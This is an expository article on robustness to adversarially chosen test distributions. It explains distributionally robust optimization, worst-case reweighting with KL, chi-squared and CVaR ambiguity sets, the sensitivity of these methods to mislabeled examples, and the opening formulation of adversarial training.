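# Robustness to adversarially chosen test distributions: worst-case reweighting and adversarial training

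## What it means for an adversary to choose the test distribution

Developers usually judge a machine learning system by its average score on new examples from the same source as its training data. Robustness to adversarially chosen test distributions is a stricter requirement, because performance must stay acceptable even when an adversary picks the source of the test cases, from a stated range of sources, to make the system do as badly as possible. The idea comes from decision theory and operations research, and machine learning researchers took it up in the mid-2000s. Two families of training methods use this idea. Worst-case reweighting makes the hardest training examples count for more, and adversarial training alters the examples to raise the model's error on them.

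The failures that motivate this work are ordinary. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays that owed its accuracy to irrelevant clues, such as hooks at the edges of the images, which do not predict illness in another clinic. Another model graded diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during its development, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor.

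### Ordinary training and what it assumes

Write each example as a pair $z=(x,y)$, where $x$ is the input (an X-ray) and $y$ the label (pneumonia or not). A model has adjustable parameters $\theta$. A loss function $\ell(\theta;z)$ scores its prediction on one example, with larger numbers for worse predictions; the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If a probability distribution $P$ describes how often each kind of pair turns up, the expected loss, or risk, is the average loss over everything $P$ can produce:

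$$R(\theta;P)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big].$$

Nobody knows $P$. Developers have $n$ examples from it, and ordinary training, which goes by the name empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on those:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;z_i).$$

This is sensible if the examples are a fair sample of $P$ and later cases also come from $P$, but either condition can fail. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possible problems, which are a sample that is too small, incorrect labels, and deployment under a different distribution. Collecting more data from $P$ does not fix the last problem, called distribution shift, because it improves the estimate of $R(\theta;P)$ while users experience $R(\theta;Q)$ for some other distribution $Q$.

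### The game

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) deals with the unknown $Q$ by preparing for the worst one. The developer names a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible test distributions, the ambiguity set (some papers call it the uncertainty set), and training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big].$$

Here "sup" means roughly the maximum. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) describes the formula as a game between a learner and an adversary. The order of play matters. The learner first commits to $\theta$, and the adversary then chooses the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ that is worst for that $\theta$. Knowing this, the learner picks the $\theta$ whose worst case is least bad.

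In a hypothetical hospital, 90% of patients are adults and 10% are children. Model A errs on 2% of adults and 40% of children, while model B errs on 6% of adults and 10% of children. Overall, A errs on 5.8% of patients and B on 6.4%, so ERM selects A. If an adversary can set the share of children anywhere between 10% and 50%, it maximizes either model's error by choosing 50%. A then errs on 21% of patients and B on 8%, so DRO selects B.

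No average score could have revealed this. A model C that errs on 5.8% of both adults and children would have the same average as A, but no change in the proportions of adults and children would raise its error rate. Testing A on ten times as many patients from the same hospital would only give a more precise estimate of the 5.8%. Real systems often behave like model A. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) gives the example of speech recognition, which is inaccurate for people with minority accents, and notes that models lose accuracy even on fresh test data collected by repeating the original procedure.

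An alternative to training for the worst distribution is to average over the plausible ones. Because expected loss is linear in the distribution, averaging over several candidates $Q$ is equivalent to training on one mixture of them. Choosing that mixture requires knowing how likely each candidate is, which the developer doesn't know. Minimizing the worst-case loss requires no such probabilities, and if the true test distribution lies in $\mathcal{Q}$, the expected loss on it cannot exceed the worst-case value. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) connects this rule with ambiguity aversion, the preference many people show for a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls over a bet on an urn with unknown proportions. That explains the rule's appeal, but a common preference is not in itself a reason to train models this way.

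Duchi and Namkoong's robust models did better on hard cases but usually had moderately worse average performance. If the actual shift is not the worst one, nothing in the formula guarantees that the robust model beats the ERM model. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) criticizes wide ambiguity sets on these grounds, because real shifts often do not follow the worst-case direction.

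### Who or what the adversary is

Sometimes the adversary is a real opponent. A spammer rewrites messages until they get through. Freiesleben and Grote mention a colored patch that paralyzed the visual flow system of self-driving cars when placed in the scene. They also describe a model for setting loan interest rates that was fair across groups at first. Within months, members of more privileged groups had learned to game it, and it was setting higher rates for marginalized groups. In cases like these, people act after seeing what the model does, which is close to the order of play in the formula.

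More often, the adversary stands for conditions that nobody controls or can forecast, such as dead pixels in a camera, a clinic's switch to a different scanner, or news that changes what people write about. These conditions aren't chosen to make the model fail, so treating them as an adversary is a deliberate exaggeration. Doing so gives a bound that holds under any of the listed conditions.

The third reading involves no future change. A model may meet exactly the distribution it trained on and still serve one group badly, because a good average can hide that group's errors. In the hospital example, a child faces a 40% error rate from the first day. Developers could measure the error for every such group if they could list them all, but *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) argues that they usually cannot, since disadvantage often falls on combinations of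 attributes that no one thought to record as a group. The paper instead considers every subpopulation above a chosen size, say 20% of the data. The adversary is then a procedure that searches these subpopulations for the one the model serves worst.

### Kinds of shift

It helps to split the distribution of examples into two factors, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$: how often each input appears, and how labels depend on inputs.

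Under covariate shift, only $p(x)$ changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The images are darker and have less contrast, but a pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian. The change can be drastic. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested only on cartoons.

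Subpopulation shift keeps the same groups and changes their proportions. In the notation of *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), the training data are a mixture $\sum_i \alpha_i p_i(x,y)$ of groups $i$, and the test data are $\sum_i \beta_i p_i(x,y)$. In *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, a model that classified land use from satellite images was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa, although both regions were in its training data. A customer with mostly African images would see much lower accuracy, even though no single image was unusual. Label shift is the special case where the groups are the labels, so the labels change frequency but the inputs for each label look the same. For example, flu season raises the share of patients who have flu but doesn't change its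 symptoms.

In domain generalization, a model must perform well in environments that are absent from training. One WILDS task is to find tumors in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training slides. Others test models on photos from camera traps in new locations or on molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds. Under subpopulation shift, a developer can give African images more weight, but here the developer has no slides from the new hospital to reweight.

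Finally, the relation between input and label can change, which many papers call concept shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of revised treatment protocols, after which the same patient record corresponds to a different outcome. This is the worst kind of shift for a model that cannot update, because an answer that used to be correct is now wrong.

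Real shifts can belong to more than one of these categories. In the WILDS satellite task, the test images come from later years than the training images, so the task combines a new environment with the question of how well a model performs in each region. Changing the proportions of groups can also change $p(y\mid x)$. If adults and children with the same recorded symptoms tend to have different illnesses, and the record omits age, then a clinic with more children has a different relation between symptoms and diagnosis. The name of a shift is therefore seldom enough to determine which defence will work, because that depends on whether the ambiguity set contains the shift.

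### Two powers

Ambiguity sets differ most in what they allow the adversary to do. Suppose a spam filter has learned to treat "hurricane" as a sign of spam because a storm-relief scam was circulating when its developers collected the training mail. One kind of adversary can only choose which cases appear. It fills the test inbox with genuine messages about hurricanes, of which the training data contained only a few, and the filter discards them. Every message could still have come from the original source, and the adversary has changed only how often each kind appears.

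Another adversary can alter each case. It removes the word "hurricane" from each spam message, and now the filter lets the messages in. The altered messages may resemble nothing in the training collection. This adversary is usually limited in how large each edit can be, whereas the first is limited in how far it can shift the frequencies.

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) explain that whether the adversary can only reweight existing cases or can also introduce new ones depends on the measure used to define the set of test distributions. An f-divergence measures how much the probabilities of the same outcomes have changed, so its sets contain only reweightings of existing cases. A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move from one outcome to another, so its sets can include distributions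 with unseen cases. Hu and colleagues likewise distinguish methods that are robust to reweighted data from methods that are robust to altered examples.

An adversary that edits inputs and one that reweights them can each do things the other cannot. Small edits will not turn an adult's X-ray into a child's, so an adversary that edits cannot raise the share of children. An adversary that reweights cannot raise the error rate of a filter that classifies every available message correctly, even if deleting one word from a message would make the filter misclassify it.

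### Why the set has to come first

Worst-case performance is undefined until we specify which test distributions the adversary may choose. In the hospital example, model B was the robust choice when children could make up as much as half of the patients. If their share can rise only from 10% to 11%, the same two models have worst cases of about 6.2% for A and 6.4% for B, so A is better by the robust criterion too.

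Neither extreme choice of $\mathcal{Q}$ is useful. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the adversary has no choice and DRO reduces to ERM. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution, the adversary can put all the probability on a single case that the model gets wrong, so any model that can make even one mistake has a worst-case error of 100%. This set also contains pairs of distributions with the same inputs and opposite labels, and no model can be right on both. Koh and colleagues therefore include in their benchmark only shifts that a model has some chance of handling. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives guarantees for arbitrary test examples, but its classifier may decline to answer.

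Choosing a set between the extremes takes judgment. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) argues that a good set excludes distributions inconsistent with the one behind the data, since guarding against them lowers average performance without any benefit. According to the paper, both standard constructions have flaws, because f-divergence sets cannot include cases beyond the existing ones and relaxed Wasserstein sets can include many invalid ones.

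Freiesleben and Grote reach a similar view from philosophy. They argue that robustness is a relation in which one thing (here, performance) stays stable while another (here, the test distribution) changes, over a limited range of changes and to within some tolerance. A hospital learns very little from being told "this model is robust", but it can check a claim like "at most 8% error for any share of children up to half" against its own patients.

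### Where the idea came from

Between 1939 and 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule of judging a choice by its worst outcome, for decisions under severe uncertainty. The rule is called maximin when applied to gains and minimax when applied to losses. In 1958 Herbert Scarf applied it to an unknown distribution, asking how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Kuhn and colleagues treat this problem as the start of DRO. Robust optimization, which Soyster proposed in 1973, dropped probabilities and guarded against the worst value of each unknown quantity. Researchers neglected it until the late 1990s, and many then found it too cautious because it gives equal weight to every value it allows for. DRO also guards against the worst case, but over distributions rather than single values.

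Early ambiguity sets, such as Scarf's, contained all distributions with the same few moments, such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share those moments, so the sets included some that ample data would rule out. In the 2010s, researchers turned to sets of distributions within an adjustable distance of the empirical distribution, and most machine learning work on distributional robustness now uses these.

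"Robust" has an older, nearly opposite meaning in statistics. Robust statistics protects an estimate from outliers, typically by giving extreme data points less influence, whereas DRO gives more influence to points with high loss. Mislabeled examples tend to have high losses, so even a few can seriously harm a DRO model. Kuhn and colleagues note that many of the classical robust estimators reappear when DRO's worst distribution in the set is replaced with the best.

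In machine learning, J. Andrew Bagnell's 2005 work on robust supervised learning argued that the distribution does not stay constant in robotics, medical diagnosis or process control. He therefore let the test distribution move by a bounded amount and derived an algorithm that wraps around existing learning methods. Hu and colleagues cite him as an early source of the f-divergence set, in which the adversary only reweights.

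In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) let the adversary delete up to $K$ features from each input, such as words in an email or pixels in an image, by setting them to zero. The limit $K$ was necessary because an adversary that could delete everything would leave no data to classify. Globerson and Roweis considered training against random deletions but decided against it because nobody knew how deletions would really be distributed.

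One of their tests used synthetic data with 20 features, one of them far more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from the test inputs with increasing probability, the error of a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, rose steadily, while the error of the robust version stayed roughly flat. The test favored the robust version, because it had been trained for exactly this kind of damage. With handwritten digits, they could also see which pixels the adversary deleted. When allowed to delete 50 pixels from a "five", it removed the ones that made the digit look most like a "three".

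## How worst-case reweighting works

In worst-case reweighting, an f-divergence limits how far the adversary can shift weight among the existing examples.

### From a ball of distributions to a list of weights

An f-divergence starts from a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ a candidate test distribution that gives no probability to anything $P$ never produces. The ratio $dQ/dP$ is how many times as often an outcome appears under $Q$ as under $P$, and the divergence is the average of $f$ applied to that ratio:

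$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}(z)\right)\right].$$

When $Q=P$, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. The choice of $f$ determines how much large ratios add to the divergence. Taking $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the KL divergence, and $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. The ambiguity set is a ball of radius $\rho$ around the training distribution $P$, containing every $Q$ with $D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho$.

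Developers have only $n$ examples from $P$, so they center the ball on the empirical distribution, which gives each example probability $1/n$. A distribution $Q$ in this ball can put probability $q_i$ on example $i$ and none on anything else. Writing $r_i=nq_i$ and $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$, Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{r}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_i\ge 0,\quad \frac1n\sum_i r_i=1,\quad \frac1n\sum_i f(r_i)\le\rho.$$

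The adversary can only assign each training example a nonnegative weight, and the weights must average 1. A weight of 3 makes an example count as if it appeared three times as often, and a weight of 0 removes it. Reweighting can't create new examples, so a larger radius doesn't help with kinds of cases that are absent from the training data.

In an experiment by Duchi and Namkoong, reweighting helped more when the training data included some examples from the test distribution. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits, with between 0% and 10% of the images replaced by typewritten digits, and tested them on typewritten digits. With 10% typewritten images, chi-squared reweighting at radius 50 cut the error from 2.1% to 0.61%. With none, it cut the error only from 17.35% to 16.78%, and it raised the error on typewritten sixes from 35.63% to 38.39%.

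### The worst weights under KL divergence

For the KL divergence, we can work out the adversary's best move by hand. It is easiest to start with a version that has no fixed radius and instead charges the adversary a price $\lambda>0$ per unit of divergence. The model is fixed at this stage, so the losses are just numbers, and the adversary maximizes

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\lambda\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i q_i=1.$$

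Adding a multiplier $\eta$ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero gives

$$\ell_i-\lambda\big(\log(nq_i)+1\big)-\eta=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q_i=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j\exp(\ell_j/\lambda)}.$$

The worst weights are proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)$. If one example's loss exceeds another's by $\lambda$, it gets about 2.7 times the weight.

To find the value the adversary achieves, note that these weights satisfy $\log(nq_i)=\ell_i/\lambda-\log A$, where $A$ is the average of $\exp(\ell_j/\lambda)$ over the examples. When we substitute this into the adversary's objective, the losses cancel and what remains is

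$$\lambda\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\!\big(\ell_i(\theta)/\lambda\big)\right).$$

The learner can minimize this expression over $\theta$ directly, so the two-player game becomes an ordinary minimization problem. *Label Distributionally Robust Losses for Multi-class Classification* (2021) applies the same derivation to the possible labels of one example. It also shows that all the weight moves to the largest loss as $\lambda$ goes to 0, and that the weights become equal as $\lambda$ goes to infinity, which makes the objective the plain average.

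If the developer fixes a radius $\rho$ instead of a price, the worst-case loss over the ball is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\left(\frac1n\sum_i\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)\right)\right\}.$$

This is a convex problem in the single number $\lambda$, so bisection solves it quickly by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the answer. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a closely related formula. One variant of its method recomputes $\lambda$ by bisection at every training step, and another learns $\lambda$ together with the model's parameters.

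### CVaR and chi-squared

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps the weights directly. The developer picks a fraction $\alpha$, and no example's weight may exceed $1/\alpha$. The adversary then does best by giving the maximum weight to the highest losses until it has used up the total, and zero to everything else. The result is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, which we can also write as

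$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\eta,0)\big]\right\}.$$

Only losses above the threshold $\eta$ contribute to the expectation. Duchi and Namkoong obtain CVaR as a limiting case of the f-divergences, with $f$ equal to 0 up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond. This choice of $f$ allows exactly the subpopulations that make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the training distribution, so CVaR bounds the loss on each.

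With the chi-squared divergence, the worst-case weights increase linearly with the loss. If $\bar\ell$ is the average loss and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the weights are $r_i=1+\sqrt{2\rho}\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/\sigma$ and the worst-case loss is $\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho}\,\sigma$, provided that none of the weights is negative. For larger radii, the formula gives some negative weights, which the adversary can't use, but Zhou and Liu (2026) show in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* that $\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho}\,\sigma$ is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

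### An example with ten cases

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on eight cases, 1 on another and 4 on the last. The average loss is 0.58. The worst fifth consists of the two hard cases, so CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ is $(1+4)/2=2.5$. KL weights at $\lambda=1$ are proportional to the exponential of the loss, which is about 1.105 for each easy case, 2.718 for the case with loss 1 and 54.6 for the case with loss 4. These sum to 66.16, so the hardest case gets $54.6/66.16$, or about 82.5% of the total weight.

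| Method | Weight on each easy case | Weight on the case with loss 1 | Weight on the case with loss 4 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (ERM) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.36 | 3.92 | 1.75 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.50 |
| KL, $\lambda=1$ | 0.17 | 0.41 | 8.25 | 3.36 |

The order of the values in the last column depends on the settings, so it isn't a ranking of the methods. At $\lambda=10$, for instance, the KL weighted loss is only 0.74.

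CVaR gives the two hard cases equal weight, although one has four times the loss of the other. The KL adversary at $\lambda=1$ gives the second-hardest case a weight of 0.41, less than it would get in ordinary training, because nearly all the weight goes to the hardest case. If both belong to a neglected group, CVaR will make the model learn from both, while KL reweighting will give little weight to the milder one until the loss on the hardest case falls.

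The weighted loss of 3.36 also differs from the penalized objective, which is $\log(6.616)\approx1.89$. The difference, 1.47, is the adversary's penalty for moving that far from equal weights. It is also the radius of the KL ball for which $\lambda=1$ is the correct Lagrange multiplier.

### The training loop

Training alternates between the two players:

1. Compute the loss of the current model on every example.
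2. Compute the adversary's weights from those losses. For KL, exponentiate each loss divided by $\lambda$ and divide by the sum. For CVaR, keep only the worst fraction $\alpha$.
3. Hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the weighted loss and move the parameters a small step downhill: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma\sum_i q_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.
4. Return to the first step, because the losses have changed.

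In the ten-case example, the weights become more even as the losses on the hard cases fall. The hardest case gets 82.5% of the weight in the first update, compared with 10% in ordinary training. If its loss later falls from 4 to 1 and the other losses stay the same, two cases will have a loss of 1, and each will get about 19% of the weight.

The third step may look like a mistake. The weights depend on the losses and the losses depend on $\theta$, but the gradient treats the weights as constants. Danskin's theorem justifies this. A small change in $\theta$ affects the worst-case loss in two ways: it changes the losses at the current weights, and it changes which weights are worst. The current weights already maximize the adversary's objective, so moving them slightly has almost no effect, just as a small step from the top of a hill barely changes one's altitude. Only the direct effect remains:

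$$\nabla_\theta\max_q\sum_i q_i\ell_i(\theta)=\sum_i q_i^*\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $q^*$ are the worst weights at the current $\theta$.

In the ten-case example, raising the hardest loss from 4 to 4.01 raises the penalized KL objective by 0.00826. Holding the weights fixed gives almost the same rise, $0.01\times0.825=0.00825$.

The theorem requires a single worst set of weights. Duchi and Namkoong note that this holds for the family of divergences in their experiments, which includes chi-squared, unless all the losses are equal. With CVaR, several examples can tie at the threshold. The objective then has a kink, and in practice training can use any of the tied sets of weights.

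Computing every loss before every update is slow on a large dataset. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) draws example $i$ with probability $q_i$ instead of multiplying gradients by weights. It then takes an ordinary gradient step, which on average has the same direction as the weighted step.

Another shortcut is to compute the KL weights within a small random batch, which *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) uses as its baseline. This weakens the adversary. With random batches of two from the ten cases, 80% of batches omit the hardest case, so its average weight across all batches is about 20% instead of 82.5%. The paper instead approximates the objective by a plain average with one term per example, which requires learning one extra number. A random batch gives an unbiased estimate of that average's gradient.

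### Choosing the radius

If the developer is worried about an unrepresentative sample, the radius should shrink as data accumulate, typically as $\rho/n$. The radius should stay fixed if the concern is distribution shift, which more data cannot remove. Hu and colleagues use this distinction to separate their work from earlier papers with nearly identical formulas.

With a shrinking radius, the chi-squared formula gives a worst-case loss of $\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho/n}\,\sigma$, which resembles the upper end of a confidence interval. In the ten-case example with $\rho=0.5$, this loss is 0.95. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, it would be 0.62, close to the plain average of 0.58. With a fixed radius of 0.5, the worst-case loss is 1.75 for either sample size.

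We can use a forecast of the shift to choose a fixed radius. In the hospital of the previous section, raising the share of children from 10% to 50% gives each child a weight of 5 and each adult a weight of 0.56, a KL divergence of about 0.51. A ball with that radius contains the forecast distribution, but also distributions that overrepresent whichever patients the model gets wrong, including adults, so the worst-case loss over the ball is higher than the loss under the forecast. These extra distributions are one reason why reweighting can end up with the same classifier as ERM, as a later section explains.

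Without a forecast, developers have to choose the divergence and radius using heuristics. Duchi and Namkoong call the general choice an open question and propose two heuristics. The first sorts the training data by the value to be predicted, splits them into five equal groups, holds out a fifth of each group, and selects the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out portion. The second tunes the settings on a small dataset from a subpopulation that is harder than average.

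They tried the second heuristic in a simulation where the relation between input and output varied continuously across groups. They trained on 1,000 examples and tuned on 100 from an intermediate group. The chosen model did well on the most extreme group, far from the tuning group, and its average performance fell only slightly. This is encouraging, but the simulated groups varied along a single dimension, which made an intermediate group a good guide to the extreme one, and real subpopulations may not vary so simply.

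A larger ball also takes more data to handle. Duchi and Namkoong study divergences whose $f$ grows like $t^k$, where $k>1$. A smaller $k$ makes large weights cheaper for the adversary and the ball correspondingly wider. They compare the worst-case loss of the trained model with the lowest worst-case loss that any model of the same type could reach, and prove that the gap shrinks with the sample size at a rate of about

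$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

For chi-squared, $k=2$ and the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, the usual rate for ordinary training, so halving the gap takes four times as much data. For $k=1.5$ it takes eight times as much, and for $k=1.25$ it takes 32 times as much. There is also a proof that no training method can improve on these rates in general, apart from logarithmic factors. The difficulty is that the adversary can put heavy weight on rare events with large losses, and the learner cannot estimate how much those events matter until it has seen some.

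Duchi and Namkoong's proof requires a measure of the model set's complexity to be finite, which it is not for some simple sets, such as the classifiers that output "yes" on some interval of the number line and "no" elsewhere. Zhou and Liu handle such cases with a different measure of complexity, but they guarantee only a rate of $n^{-1/(2k_*)}$. For chi-squared, this rate is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the gap takes 16 times as much data.

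### Setting a tolerable loss instead

Many developers would find it easier to name a loss they can tolerate than a radius. Robust satisficing takes that tolerable loss, $\tau$, as its input. It then looks for the model with the smallest number $k$, called the fragility, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\tau+k\,D(Q,\hat P)\quad\text{for every distribution }Q,$$

where $\hat P$ is the empirical distribution and $D$ a measure of distance. (This $k$ is unrelated to the exponent above.) No distribution is off limits, but the loss may exceed $\tau$ only in proportion to how far $Q$ is from the data.

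If $D$ is the KL divergence, the condition holds for every $Q$ exactly when $k\log\big(\frac1n\sum_i\exp(\ell_i/k)\big)\le\tau$. The fragility then replaces $\lambda$ in the earlier formula, and the weights are again exponential in the loss. In the ten-case example, a tolerance of 1.89 gives a fragility of 1, and a stricter tolerance of 1.11 gives a fragility of about 2.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, apply the idea to classifiers because accuracy counts low-confidence and high-confidence mistakes equally. On medical diagnosis tasks, their models predicted about as well as the alternatives and were generally less fragile.

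*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (August 2026) compares how well DRO and robust satisficing use partial knowledge about a shift. It measures distance by how far probability has to move (the Wasserstein distance of the next section), so its results apply to reweighting only by analogy. Let $d$ be the distance between the training and test distributions, and $L$ the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data move. The paper's upper bound on the extra loss of ERM contains the term $Ld$. DRO reduces the distance in this term to the part of the shift that lies outside the ball, but adds a penalty that grows with the radius. Robust satisficing keeps the full distance and reduces the rate from $L$ to the fragility $k$, but adds a penalty equal to the extra training loss it allows.

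If the developer knows how large the shift will be but not its direction, the comparison favors DRO. Setting the radius to $d$ removes the shift term, whereas robust satisficing still has $kd$. If the developer knows the direction, such as rising demand for a product, but has to guess the size, robust satisficing has the better bound when the guessed distance is at most $1-k/L$ of the true one. With a fragility $k$ of half $L$, the guess must be at most half the true distance. If the guess is correct or too high, the bounds do not show which method is better, because DRO covers the shift but has a larger penalty.

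These comparisons are between upper bounds, and a better bound need not mean a better model. In the paper's example, the loss is $|1-xz|$, where $x$ is a decision between 0 and 1 and the outcome $z$ is always 1 in training. DRO with any radius below 1 picks $x=1$, as ERM does, so the two have the same loss under any shift. Robust satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 picks $x=0.4$. If $z$ moves to 3, its loss is 0.2, compared with 2 for DRO and ERM, but if $z$ stays at 1, its loss is 0.6 and theirs is 0. The paper's simulations of stock ordering do match the pattern of the bounds. Calibrating either the radius or the tolerance still requires information about the shift that the training data alone cannot provide.

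### Mislabeled examples attract the weight

A high loss can mean that an example is hard or that its label is wrong. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded label. A loss of 4 corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. Suppose the hardest of the ten cases is a photograph of a cat mislabeled "dog", and the model gives "cat" a probability of 98%. KL reweighting then puts 82.5% of the weight on training the model to predict the wrong label. A better model would give "cat" an even higher probability, so the mislabeled example would get even more weight.

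Hu and colleagues show that a solution of f-divergence DRO is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss function, one that rises faster where the loss is already high. Steep losses are known to be sensitive to outliers, and Hu and colleagues warn people who use DRO for regression to take extra care that the dataset contains none.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found that this happens in practice. DRO performed relatively poorly on large real datasets with subpopulation shift, and its accuracy was unstable during training. In experiments on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, they traced the instability to outliers. Training became steadier after they removed suspected outliers and unstable again when they flipped 20% of the labels.

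Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), assumes that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data is contaminated. In each batch, it discards the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. With $\epsilon=0.1$, DORO discards the case with loss 4 from the ten-case example. CVaR over the worst fifth of the remaining nine drops from 2.5 to 0.6, and the KL share of the case with loss 1 rises from 4% to 24%. DORO improved accuracy and stability in their experiments, which also included photographs of celebrities and online comments.

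In the same example, if the case with loss 4 was a correctly labeled patient with a rare disease, DORO has discarded the case that DRO was supposed to protect. We cannot tell a labeling error from a rare case using only the losses in one batch, so $\epsilon$ has to be large enough to remove the errors but small enough to keep the minority. Choosing it well requires checking performance on the minority, and Zhai and colleagues leave open how to select a model without group labels. *Contextures* (2025), which revisits DORO, also cautions that solving the DRO problem is much easier than performing well under a shift.

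If mislabeled examples are the main concern, the weights can favor low-loss examples instead. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) uses the same kind of ball but picks the distribution in it with the lowest loss. In the penalized KL version, the weights are proportional to $\exp(-\ell_i/\lambda)$, and at $\lambda=1$ the hardest of the ten cases gets 0.24% of the mass. This reduces the influence of bad labels, but it also reduces the influence of hard cases that are labeled correctly.

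There is some evidence that the conflict is milder in practice than the ten cases suggest. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a group of models that give extra weight to high-loss examples. With 10% or 20% of the training images mislabeled in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the method still beat both ordinary training and a version that gave the extra weight to randomly chosen examples. The paper's explanation is that the loss on a mislabeled image fluctuates during training, while the loss on an underrepresented group stays high, so the group is selected more consistently. That is plausible for random mistakes, but systematic ones, such as annotators always confusing the same two breeds of dog, would also produce consistently high losses.

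Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue for treating contamination and distribution shift separately, because contamination corrupts the data before training and a shift changes the distribution afterward. They propose that any combined method should reduce to standard outlier-robust learning when there is no shift and to standard DRO when there are no outliers. Many earlier proposals fail at least one of these checks. Their method passes both, and its error grows with the square root of the contaminated fraction. It uses a Wasserstein ball instead of f-divergences, which could amplify the outliers. The guarantee covers only models that make predictions from a weighted sum of the input features.

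## How adversarial training fits the same framework

Adversarial training keeps the weight of every training example fixed and lets the adversary alter the inputs instead. This is also a form of DRO, with an ambiguity set that limits how far probability mass may move.

### One altered input at a time

Suppose a model classifies the pair $(x,y)$ correctly, and an adversary may change $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. A pointwise adversarial example is an input $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ to which the model gives a label other than $y$. With images, researchers usually measure distance by the largest change to any one pixel (the infinity norm) or by Euclidean distance (the 2-norm). When $\epsilon$ is small, people often can't see the change.

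Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated adversarial training as an optimization problem. Their objective replaces the loss on each example with the worst loss within the budget, and then averages over the examples:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{d(x_i',x_i)\le\epsilon}\ell\big(\theta;(x_i',y_i)\big).$$

The label $y_i$ stays the same, so the objective assumes that no change of size $\epsilon$ alters the right answer.

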